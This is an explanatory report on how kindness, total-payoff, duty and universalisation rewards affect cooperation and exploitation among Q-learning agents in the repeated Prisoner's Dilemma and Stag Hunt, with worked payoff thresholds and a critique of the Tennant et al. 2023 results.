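# Can Fair or Kind Agents Cooperate Without Being Exploited? Reward Designs in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt

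## The games, the learning agents and what counts as exploitation

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are two of the best-known social dilemmas in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a social dilemma, all the players would do well if they all cooperated, but each has some reason not to. In both games, two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If the same two players meet for many rounds, each can respond to what the other did earlier, and cooperation that would be foolish in a single round may become worthwhile.

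Most of the theory assumes that players want points for themselves. The designer of an artificial agent can instead build one that values kindness, equality or a moral duty, where "values" means only that the quantity the agent maximises depends on something besides its own score. Two such agents may cooperate very well with each other, but it is less clear whether one can cooperate with an opponent that maximises only its own score without being exploited. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made the first systematic comparison of such agents. They gave learning agents several rewards modelled on moral theories, paired these agents with each other and with selfish ones, and recorded who cooperated and who exploited whom.

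### Two games and two reasons to defect

Tennant and colleagues used these payoffs. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Stag Hunt | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
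| Row defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two games differ only in the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is 5 each in the Stag Hunt and 3 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story behind the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag without a partner gets next to nothing.

The standard letters for a player's payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Here T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1 in both games, while R is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5 in the Stag Hunt. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) lists the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection (R >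 P) and more than being the lone cooperator (R > S). It must also pay more than taking turns at defecting (2R > T + S), which holds in both the Prisoner's Dilemma (6 > 5) and the Stag Hunt (10 > 5). Finally, players must have a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts a size on each motive, with greed as T − R and fear as P − S. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above both equal 1. In the Stag Hunt fear is still 1 but greed is −1, since a player who defects on a cooperator throws away a point. (Tennant and colleagues also ran a third game, the Volunteer's Dilemma or Chicken, which has greed without fear.)

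A selfish player's best move in a single round depends on what it expects the opponent to do in the Stag Hunt, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average, and defecting earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Defecting is better by exactly one point, whatever p is. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, and defecting still earns 2 + 2p. The two are equal at p = 1/2, so a selfish player should cooperate if it thinks p is higher than that and defect if it thinks p is lower.

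The Stag Hunt therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because in each of them neither player can gain by switching alone. Selfish players can reach mutual cooperation, the better outcome, but they need enough confidence in each other. Consistent with this, *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* confirms, for a Stag Hunt with different payoffs, the finding that optimistic learners coordinate better.

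### When a cooperator counts as exploited

Here, a player exploits another when it gains by defecting while the other cooperates. In one such round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1, instead of the 3 each gets when both cooperate. Runs last thousands of rounds and mix many kinds of behaviour, so we need a measure of how badly a player has fared, and there are two natural ones.

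One measure of exploitation is how far the victim's payoff falls below the security payoff, the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. The security payoff is 2 per round in both games. A player can guarantee 2 by defecting every round, which earns it either 4 or 2. It cannot guarantee more, because against an opponent that always defects, it gets 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. The shortfall is what the victim lost by not defecting every round. The other measure is the payoff gap, the opponent's average payoff minus the victim's.

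When a player cooperates in every round and its opponent defects in every round, the player counts as exploited under both measures. It earns 1 and the opponent earns 4, a shortfall of 1 and a gap of 3. The measures disagree when a player always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates for three rounds out of four and defects in the fourth. The player averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2.5 and the opponent (3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.25. The player is exploited according to the gap, which is 0.75, but not according to the security standard, because it earns half a point more than the 2 it could have guaranteed itself.

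In both games, the two payoffs in any round add up to at least 4, so if one player averages less than 2, the other must average more than 2. A shortfall therefore always comes with a gap. The two disagree only when there is a gap without a shortfall, which happens often.

In the Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 4 when cooperating would have earned it 5, so it does better than its victim but worse than if it had cooperated. This looks more like failed coordination than one player taking advantage of the other, though the victim is no better off for it. Both measures are also zero when two players defect on each other forever, even though each earns less per round than under mutual cooperation, by one point in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three in the Stag Hunt. Any agent can make itself safe by always defecting, but it is harder to be safe and still collect R when the other player is willing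 to cooperate.

### Game payoff, intrinsic reward and Q-learning

A player's game payoff is the number of points it scores under the rules. Its intrinsic reward is what its designer built it to maximise. The two are the same for a selfish learner but differ for the moral agents in the 2023 study, which can earn a high intrinsic reward while their game payoff is very low. This report always measures shortfall and gap in game payoffs. If it used intrinsic rewards, a designer could make exploitation disappear from the results by changing an agent's reward, without changing how many points it scores.

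All the learners in the study use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Each learner keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each combination of situation and move. The Q-value estimates the total reward from making that move and playing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. In these games the situation, or "state", is the pair of moves the two players made in the previous round. There are four such pairs and two possible moves, so the table has eight entries.

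Each round then goes as follows. The learner looks up the current state. Usually it makes the move with the higher Q-value, but with some probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks a move at random, because otherwise it might never find out what the neglected move is worth. It receives its reward r and sees the new state s′. Then it adjusts the one entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

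The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the move's value. It adds the reward just received to the highest estimated value of any action in the new state, reduced by the discount factor γ. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves toward the new estimate.

Suppose a selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a learning rate α = 0.01 and a discount factor γ = 0.90. Both players cooperated last round, and the learner's entry for defecting in that state is 10. It defects, the opponent cooperates again, and the learner receives 4. If its higher entry in the new state, where it alone defected, is 12, the new estimate is 4 + 0.90 × 12 = 14.8. This is 4.8 above the old entry, but the learner adds only 0.01 × 4.8 = 0.048, which raises the entry from 10 to 10.048, so learning takes many rounds.

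To turn this into a moral agent, the designer changes only r. The opponent sees the agent's moves but not its reward, so the reward can protect the agent only by changing how it plays.

### The design of the 2023 study

Tennant and colleagues had each pair of agents play 10,000 rounds, with a learning rate (α) of 0.01 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.90, and repeated every pairing 100 times with different random seeds and starting states. All Q-values began at 0. Exploration fell linearly from 100% in the first round to 0 in the last, so the agents moved at random at first and by the end always chose the move with the highest Q-value. The researchers tried several learning rates with pairs of selfish learners, found that the choice did not affect the results, and used the smallest.

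They also set each learner against opponents that do not learn. Always Defect and Always Cooperate do what their names suggest, and a random player cooperates or defects with equal chance. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*, Tit for Tat won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, and won again when he repeated it with 62 participants who all knew about its earlier success.

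The study's headline percentages are the shares of the 100 runs in which the last round was mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or one player defecting on the other. This works well if the agents have settled into stable behavior, but if a pair is still alternating when the run stops, its label depends on which round happened to be last.

The study also reports three totals over all 10,000 rounds: the sum of both players' payoffs, a score for how equal the payoffs were in each round, and the lower of the two payoffs in each round. The last total can mislead as a measure of exploitation. If two players take turns defecting on each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each averages 2.5, so there is no shortfall and no gap over time, but the lower payoff is 1 in every round.

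### Selfish learners against each other

Pairs of selfish agents provide a baseline for judging how a caring agent fares against a selfish one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these pairs ended in mutual defection in all 100 runs. In the Stag Hunt, they did so in 36% of runs, and the rest ended in mutual cooperation or with only one player defecting.

The random opening phase partly explains both numbers. While exploration is near 100%, each learner faces an opponent that cooperates about half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against such an opponent earns 3 per round and cooperating earns 2, whatever happened in the previous round, so both learners end the phase with tables that favour defection in every state. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) derived a matching result analytically in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*: under uniformly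 random play, Always Defect is the only policy consistent with the Q-values a learner arrives at. In the Stag Hunt, both moves earn an average of 3 against an opponent that cooperates half the time, so luck in the early rounds probably decides which move a pair settles on.

The amount of exploration matters too. When Tennant and colleagues held it at a steady 5% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of selfish learners no longer reached a consistent outcome. They defected on each other in a third of runs, the first player exploited the second in another third, and the second exploited the first in the rest. The learners had updated quickly on their earliest experiences and then stayed stuck in the behaviour they had learned.

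The selfish learner does not reliably maximize its own reward either. Against Tit for Tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to defect in every run. With a discount factor of 0.90, cooperating with Tit for Tat forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.90) = 30, while defecting forever is worth only 4 + 0.90 × 20 = 22, because the learner gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round. In the Stag Hunt, it ended up in mutual defection with Tit for Tat half the time, although cooperating would have earned it 5 per round instead of 2.

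Other researchers have found selfish learners that do cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, used a close relative of Q-learning with the same four states. With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, 1% exploration and a discount factor of 0.98, their learners ended up cooperating almost always. They settled on win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), which cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. Learning took on the order of a million rounds, a hundred times the length of a run in Tennant and colleagues' study. Without random fluctuations, the learning process reached this strategy from at most 40–50% of starting points, and fluctuations roughly doubled that.

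Bertrand and colleagues proved that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can switch from Always Defect to win-stay, lose-shift if its initial Q-values are optimistic enough. As the learner defects, its Q-value for defecting falls toward the true value of endless mutual defection and eventually drops below the initial Q-value for cooperating, which it has not yet tried. With the payoffs used by Tennant and colleagues, endless mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.90) = 20, so the Q-value for cooperating would have to start above 20, but all of their Q-values started at 0.

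A better start would not have been enough with these payoffs, though. When both players use win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects once gains T − R immediately. Both players defect in the next round, so the player loses R − P, and then cooperation resumes. The strategy holds only if the discounted loss exceeds the gain, so Bertrand and colleagues require γ > (T − R)/(R − P). With Tennant and colleagues' numbers, the right-hand side is (4 − 3)/(3 − 2) = 1, so the condition cannot be met because a discount factor is always below 1. At γ = 0.90, the player gains 1 from defecting and loses only 0.9.

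Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, set a stricter test. They asked when learners that never stop exploring find win-stay, lose-shift more stable than Always Defect, and so spend more time playing it. This requires a minimum discount factor, which for very small exploration rates simplifies to greed plus fear, divided by R − P. The payoffs that Barfuss and Meylahn used give (0.5 + 0.2)/1 = 0.7, below the discount factor of 0.98 they used. Those of Tennant and colleagues give (1 + 1)/1 = 2, which no discount factor can reach. The formula is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, but it separated cooperative from uncooperative settings well across 13,680 combinations of parameters, each simulated for 200 million rounds from ten starting points.

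One cooperative strategy, "grim trigger", is stable under the payoffs of Tennant and colleagues. A player using it cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. Two such players earn 30 each by the calculation above, and a defector would get 22, so neither gains by defecting. But the arrangement is fragile, because one exploratory defection ends the cooperation, and it resumes only if both players happen to cooperate in the same round. Meylahn and Schäfer found that it almost never appeared in their simulations. Barfuss and Meylahn, and Bertrand and colleagues, note that Tit for Tat is not a stable outcome of this kind of learning, despite its tournament wins.

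The selfish learner in Tennant and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma is thus about the least promising partner that selfish learning produces. It defects even against opponents with whom cooperation would earn it more reward, and the most robust form of selfish cooperation cannot be sustained in this game. An agent that this learner exploits might do much better with an equally selfish partner in a game where the temptation to defect is smaller relative to the gain from mutual cooperation.

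## Rewards for kindness and for the total payoff

The most direct way to make an agent more generous than the selfish learner is to reward it for cooperating. Tennant and colleagues tried two such rewards. The kindness reward gives the agent 5 for each round in which it cooperates and 0 for each round in which it defects, whatever the opponent does. The total-payoff reward gives it the sum of both players' game payoffs. They call the kindness agent "Virtue-kindness", because it represents the ethics of good character, and the total-payoff agent "Utilitarian", after the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total utility. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) describe using this sum as the objective as the dominant approach to getting several learning agents to cooperate.

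### The games in the agents' own values

Here is what each agent receives for every combination of moves.

| Agent's move, opponent's move | Kindness reward, both games | Total payoff, Prisoner's Dilemma | Total payoff, Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Cooperate, defect | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With these rewards, neither agent faces a dilemma or needs to know anything about its opponent in a single round, because cooperating is the best move in both games whatever the opponent does. The kindness agent loses 5 whenever it defects. The total-payoff agent loses 1 by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, regardless of the opponent's move. In the Stag Hunt, it loses 5 by defecting on a cooperator and 1 by defecting on a defector.

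Repetition makes no difference to the kindness agent, because its future rewards depend only on its own future moves. The total-payoff agent's future rewards also depend on the opponent's moves, so in principle it could gain by defecting now if that made the opponent cooperate for long enough afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this doesn't work against the selfish learner, because it learns to defect against everyone.

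The two rewards also differ in how easy they are to learn from. When Tennant and colleagues fixed exploration at 5% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of kindness agents still learned to cooperate, but pairs of total-payoff agents ended up in each of the four combinations of moves about a quarter of the time. This is probably because a total-payoff agent gets a reward of at least 4 whichever move it makes. Its Q-values start at 0, so the move it tries first soon has a higher Q-value than the one it has not tried, whereas a kindness agent that tries defecting first gets no reward for it.

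### How much kindness is enough

Most people who care about others do not care about them exactly as much as themselves, and a designer need not build an agent that does. Suppose the agent maximises

own payoff + w × the other player's payoff,

where w is the kindness weight. A selfish agent has w = 0 and the total-payoff agent has w = 1. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, define altruists this way and derive the weights at which they start to cooperate. (The kindness reward does not fit on this scale, because it ignores both players' payoffs.)

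Against a cooperator, the agent gets R + wR for cooperating and T + wS for defecting. Cooperation is better if w(R − S) > T − R, that is, if

w > (T − R)/(R − S).

The numerator is what the agent would gain by defecting, and the denominator is what the other player would lose. Against a defector, the agent gets S + wT for cooperating and P + wP for defecting, so it cooperates if

w > (P − S)/(T − P).

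The numerator is what the agent gives up by cooperating, and the denominator is what the defector gains from that cooperation. The table gives both thresholds for the two main games and for two variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| T, R, P, S | Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Weight needed to cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (main Prisoner's Dilemma) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
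| 4, 5, 2, 1 (Stag Hunt) | none | 1/2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

In the main Prisoner's Dilemma, the thresholds coincide at w = 1/2. An agent with a lower weight defects against everyone, and an agent with a higher weight cooperates with everyone, so no weight produces an agent that cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. The thresholds coincide because, with the payoffs Tennant and colleagues chose, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Alger and Weibull note that the thresholds coincide whenever T − R = P − S, that is, whenever greed equals fear.

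*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) derives the same number differently. It calculates the smallest fraction of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best joint outcome stable. For a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c points to give the other player b, that fraction is c/(b − c), which is 1 here. A player who gets its own payoff plus the whole total counts its own points twice and the other's once, which is the same as w = 1/2.

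Lowering S from 1 to 0 separates the thresholds. With payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0, cooperating with a defector lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 instead of 1, while defecting on a cooperator still raises it by 1. Against a cooperator, an agent with w = 1/2 values cooperating at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4, so it cooperates. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting at 2 + 1 = 3, so it defects. Any weight between 1/3 and 1 produces this conditional cooperation, even though the reward has no term for reciprocity. The total-payoff agent has w = 1, so it is indifferent about whether to cooperate with a defector.

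The payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 reverse this. An agent with w = 1/2 values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and defecting at 5 + 0 = 5. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and defecting at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. So it defects on those who cooperate and cooperates with those who defect, and it does so for any weight between 1/4 and 2/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, so a moderately kind agent prefers to do it. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by only 3, so the agent prefers it only if its weight is above 2/3. A selfish opponent can therefore exploit a moderately kind agent by defecting, and the agent's threats to stop cooperating would not be very credible.

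Two moderately kind agents can take advantage of each other in the same way. Alger and Weibull cite a 1988 result by Lindbeck and Weibull in which people save too little for old age because they know that others who care about them will help. Everyone would be better off if they could all commit to not helping.

In practice the agent has to guess what its opponent will do. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, works out the weight an agent needs in a single round if it expects cooperation with probability q:

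w > [(P − S) + qK] / [(T − P) − qK], where K = (T − R) − (P − S).

K is greed minus fear. At q = 0 and q = 1 the formula reduces to the two thresholds above. A higher q lowers the weight needed when fear is larger than greed, as with 4, 3, 2, 0, and raises it when greed is larger, as with 5, 3, 1, 0. An agent with w = 1/2 in the 4, 3, 2, 0 game cooperates only if it thinks q is above 2/3. Its kindness makes the Prisoner's Dilemma something like a Stag Hunt, in which two such agents can settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection depending on what they expect of each other.

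Some evidence from people fits these thresholds. In an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that Hashidate discusses, T, P and S stayed at 7, 2 and 1 while R rose from 3 to 6. This lowers the weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator from 2 to 1/5. The share of people who cooperated rose from 23% to 60%. The result only weakly supports this particular model, since almost any account of cooperation would predict more cooperation when the reward for it is higher.

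In the Stag Hunt, even a selfish player cooperates with a known cooperator, so a kindness weight matters only when the opponent might defect or is certain to. A selfish player needs 50% confidence that its opponent will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Hashidate's formula, applied to the Stag Hunt payoffs, lowers this threshold to 20% for an agent with w = 1/4 and to zero for one with w = 1/2. Kindness lowers the threshold because even a lone cooperator raises its partner's payoff from 2 to 4. In the pure coordination game that Alger and Weibull study, two players who choose differently both get nothing, and no amount of altruism removes the outcome in which both stick to the worse option.

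### Results against cooperators and defectors

The total-payoff agent, with w = 1, is well above the thresholds in both main games, and the kindness agent gets more for cooperating whatever its opponent does. Both behaved accordingly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, kindness and total-payoff agents reached mutual cooperation in 100% of runs, both with their own kind and with each other. They never ended a run by exploiting anyone. (A half-and-half blend of the kindness reward with a reward for equality behaved almost identically.)

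Against the selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the kind agent and the agent rewarded for the total payoff both ended up exploited in 100% of runs. By the last round, the kind agent suffers the full shortfall of 1 and the full gap of 3. Averages over the whole run look milder because both players often move at random early on. If we assume that each agent makes its final choice whenever it is not exploring, the kind agent averages about 1.75 per round and the selfish learner about 3.25. The shortfall is then only 0.25, but this understates the exploitation, since the random moves that reduce the shortfall disappear as training ends.

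Always Defect exploited both agents in every run of both games, because each agent gets a higher reward for cooperating with a defector than for defecting back.

The random player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a less clear case. Both agents learned to cooperate with it every time, and Tennant and colleagues count them as exploited whenever it defects, which is half the time. The kind agent earns 3 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 2, which is no less than its security payoff. The random player averages 3.5, or 1.5 more than the kind agent.

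### Why a selfish learner exploits a partner at its own expense

In the Stag Hunt, the selfish learner cooperated with the kind agents in over 55% of runs but exploited them in up to 43%. Yet exploiting them earned it one point less per round than cooperating, and left its partner worse off too.

Earlier theory suggests that this should not happen. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that if just one of the two players cares enough about the other, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome of learning. The proof assumes that players form beliefs about their partner, update them in the right direction and choose the best response. The kind player always cooperates, so the selfish player becomes more confident in its partner's cooperation and cooperates too once that confidence passes the critical level.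 The Stag Hunt in the 2023 study meets the theorem's conditions.

In their own experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer used learners that directly adjust the probability of each move. They found that one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though it did not guarantee a good outcome. Their game also gave players more reason to cooperate than the game of Tennant and colleagues. A player who did not hunt the stag got 1 whatever the other did, against 2 for hunting together, so it gave up half of what it could have earned. In the game of Tennant and colleagues, the exploiter gives up only a fifth.

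The random opening phase may explain the 43%, though this is an inference that Tennant and colleagues did not test. The kind agent starts by moving at random, like every other learner, so at first the selfish learner earns the same average reward from either move, just as it does against another selfish learner. Chance could then lead it to favor defecting before its partner begins to cooperate more often. Halfway through the run, the kind agent cooperates about 75% of the time, and cooperating with it earns 4 on average against 3.5 for defecting, but by then the selfish learner may already be in the habit of defecting.

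The habit could persist because learning is slow. All Q-values start at 0 and all payoffs are positive, so a Q-value tends to rise each time the learner uses it. Exploiting a constant cooperator forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.90) = 40, but with a learning rate of 0.01, its Q-value reaches only about 25 after 1,000 uses. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the learner uses each of the eight Q-values 1,250 times on average. The Q-value for cooperating may stay lower only because the learner has cooperated less often.

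A similar problem among agents that share a reward is called "relative over-generalization". *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three moves, one of which gives the highest reward, but only if both agents choose it. That move looks worse than the others unless the partner chooses it at least two times in five. A partner exploring at random chooses it one time in three, so both agents come to choose it less often.

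The selfish learner's behaviour toward Always Cooperate fits this explanation. In the Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with that opponent, against which cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 4 from the first round. Once fully trained, a kindness agent makes the same moves as Always Cooperate, but in the early rounds it is still exploring. If this explanation is right, a designer could avoid much of the exploitation in the Stag Hunt by having the kind agent cooperate from the start instead of learning to by trial and error. That would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the selfish learner defects against Always Cooperate in every run.

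Longer training might also shrink the 43%. Tennant and colleagues ran only the pairings that included the equality agent for 50,000 rounds. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) suggests caution about short runs. With the same learning rate of 0.01 but a different exploration rule, some pairs of Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma still appeared to be in a temporary phase of cooperation after 100,000 steps, and the starting Q-values affected the course of learning.

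### Does it matter if the agent gets what it values?

"Exploited" is arguably the wrong word for these agents. The kindness agent is rewarded for cooperating, and it cooperates. Tennant and colleagues found that its intrinsic reward stayed about the same whoever it played. The total-payoff agent's reward fell against selfish opponents, but cooperating was still its best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gets a reward of 5 per round when it is exploited and would get 4 if it defected back, because cooperating loses it one point and gives its opponent two more.

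For the total-payoff agent, this is a fairly good defence in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where exploitation produces a total of 5 and full cooperation produces 6. It is weaker in the Stag Hunt, where exploitation produces 5 and full cooperation produces 10. Exploitation there loses half the total payoff, which is what the agent values, so a design that got the selfish learner to cooperate would be better by the agent's own standard.

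The kindness agent gets a reward of 5 for cooperating whether the two players earn 10 points between them or 5, so its reward doesn't show whether its kindness helps anyone. The points may also belong to someone else. If the agent is bargaining or sharing resources on behalf of a person, that person loses a point per round compared with what always defecting would have secured, even though the agent still gets its reward of 5.

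Xu and colleagues object to maximizing the total payoff because it ignores who gets the points. They argue that, taken strictly, this goal could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, since the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They propose replacing each payoff with its logarithm, which makes a loss count for more when a player has little. They derive that an agent that weights the other player's log payoff by w will cooperate with a cooperator when w exceeds log(T/R)/log(R/S), or about 0.26 in the main Prisoner's Dilemma. The same reasoning gives a threshold of log(P/S)/log(T/P), or 1, for cooperating with a defector. With raw payoffs, a kind agent in this game either always cooperated or always defected, but with log payoffs, an agent with a weight between 0.26 and 1 cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

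Even at w = 1, this agent is only indifferent between being exploited and mutual defection, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying payoffs, and 1 × 4 equals 2 × 2. This protection against exploitation depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 points to every payoff leaves greed and fear unchanged but narrows the range of weights that give conditional cooperation to between about 0.44 and 0.56.

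## A duty not to defect against a cooperator

An agent that weighs payoffs, or their logarithms, cooperates conditionally only if the payoff values happen to favor doing so. A designer can avoid this by making the reward depend directly on what the opponent did. Tennant and colleagues tried this with a duty reward, which gives the agent −5 if it defects after a round in which the opponent cooperated, and 0 otherwise. They call it "Deontological", after the ethics of duty associated with Immanuel Kant, and base the rule on a norm of conditional cooperation. The reward does not include either player's game payoff.

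The agent's situation depends on the previous round, which can take four forms.

| Agent's last move, opponent's last move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now | What Tit for Tat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | −5 | Cooperate |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 | −5 | Cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | Defect |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | Defect |

The penalty protects any opponent that has just cooperated, including one that the agent has just exploited. After the opponent defects, both moves bring the same reward, so the agent may forgive, retaliate or choose at random. Neither Tit for Tat nor Always Cooperate ever incurs the penalty. The duty reward is weaker than Tit for Tat because it permits retaliation without requiring it.

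### What the agent learns

Training leaves the agent exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting after its opponent defects. Cooperating earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state whose best Q-value is still the initial 0, so the Q-values for cooperating never change. The Q-values for defecting after a defection stay at 0 for the same reason. Only two of the eight Q-values ever change, the ones for defecting against an opponent that has just cooperated. The first time the agent tries this, the Q-value falls to 0.01 × (−5) = −0.05, already below the 0 for cooperating.

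The agent can thus learn its duty from one bad experience in each of the two states. This is probably why pairs of duty agents still learned to cooperate when Tennant and colleagues fixed exploration at 5%, while pairs of total-payoff agents did not.

With the usual exploration schedule, duty agents reached mutual cooperation in 100% of runs in both main games, with each other and with the kindness and total-payoff agents. They never ended a run exploiting any partner. Once two duty agents have both cooperated, each must cooperate again, so only exploration can interrupt their cooperation. If each tosses a coin to choose its move after the other defects, the pair gets from mutual defection back to mutual cooperation in fewer than three rounds on average. Two Tit for Tat players remain stuck in mutual defection, and after a lone defection they take turns defecting.

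### An unexplained difference between two defectors

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish learner exploited the duty agent in 100% of runs. Always Defect exploited it in half of its runs, and the other half ended in mutual defection. Yet by the end of training, the selfish learner made the same moves as Always Defect.

Tennant and colleagues explain in their appendix that the agent got its result against Always Defect because the reward allows it to play randomly against a defector. An agent that does so averages 1.5 per round, half the shortfall of an agent that always cooperates, while the defector averages 3. But they don't explain, in the figures or the appendix, why the same indifference did not protect the agent against the selfish learner.

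Learning cannot account for the difference under the reward as defined. In the last round, both opponents have just defected, and the duty agent's two Q-values for that situation are exactly 0 in both cases, so its move depends entirely on how the program breaks the tie. The program may have picked the first move on its list in one set of experiments and a random move in the other, though this is a guess. Random tie-breaking also fits poorly with the result against the random player. Tennant and colleagues report that every moral agent except the equality agent always cooperated with that player, whereas a duty agent that chose at random after each defection would defect in about a quarter of rounds.

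So the 100% figure is weak evidence that this duty gets an agent exploited. An agent that follows the duty perfectly could be exploited by a constant defector in every round, or only in the first.

The appendix also reports that the duty agent earned less intrinsic reward against selfish learners than against cooperative ones. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, under which the agent should earn more against selfish learners because they rarely cooperate and so give it few chances to break the rule. If both agents make their final choices whenever they are not exploring, the duty agent should incur about 1,670 penalties per run with a cooperative learner and about 830 with a selfish one. A duty agent that could choose its partners would therefore have a reason to choose defectors, as later experiments on partner choice found.

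In the Stag Hunt, the duty agent did about as well against the selfish learner as the kind agents did, and Always Defect again exploited it about half the time.

How the duty agent responds to defection, which the rule leaves open, also affects what a selfish opponent gains by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent gives up 1 point now by cooperating. If the duty agent tosses a coin after defections, the opponent's cooperation raises the chance that the agent cooperates next round from 1/2 to 1. The agent's cooperation is worth 2 points to the opponent, so the expected gain is 1 point, or 0.9 after discounting, slightly less than the point given up. Against Tit for Tat, the discounted gain is 1.8 points. A duty agent would make cooperation worthwhile if it forgave fewer than about 44% of defections. This would help only against an opponent that learns to respond to such incentives,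 and the selfish learner in this study defected even against Tit for Tat.

### What if everyone did the same?

Kant's best-known test of duty is quite different from a penalty for betraying cooperators. It asks whether you could want everyone to act as you do. Alger and Weibull, whose work on altruism supplied the thresholds for the kindness weight, turned a version of this test into a utility function for an agent they call *Homo moralis*. As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarises the idea, the moral choice is the one that would be best if everyone made it. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) gives the formula:

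utility = (1 − k) · payoff(x, y) + k · payoff(x, x).

Here x is the agent's strategy, y is the opponent's, and payoff(x, y) is what the agent earns when it plays x against y. The second term is what the agent would earn if the opponent also played x, so the agent still cares only about its own payoff, actual or hypothetical. The degree of morality k runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for one that considers only what would happen if everyone did the same.

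Suppose the agent plays a single round of the main Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperator. Cooperating is worth 3, because the agent gets 3 both in the actual round and in the hypothetical case where both players make the same choice. Defecting is worth 4(1 − k) + 2k = 4 − 2k, because the agent gets 4 in the actual round but would get only 2 if both defected. Cooperating is therefore better if k > 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1(1 − k) + 3k = 1 + 2k and defecting is worth 2, so cooperating is again better if k > 1/2. An agent with k above 1/2 thus cooperates whatever it expects the opponent to do.

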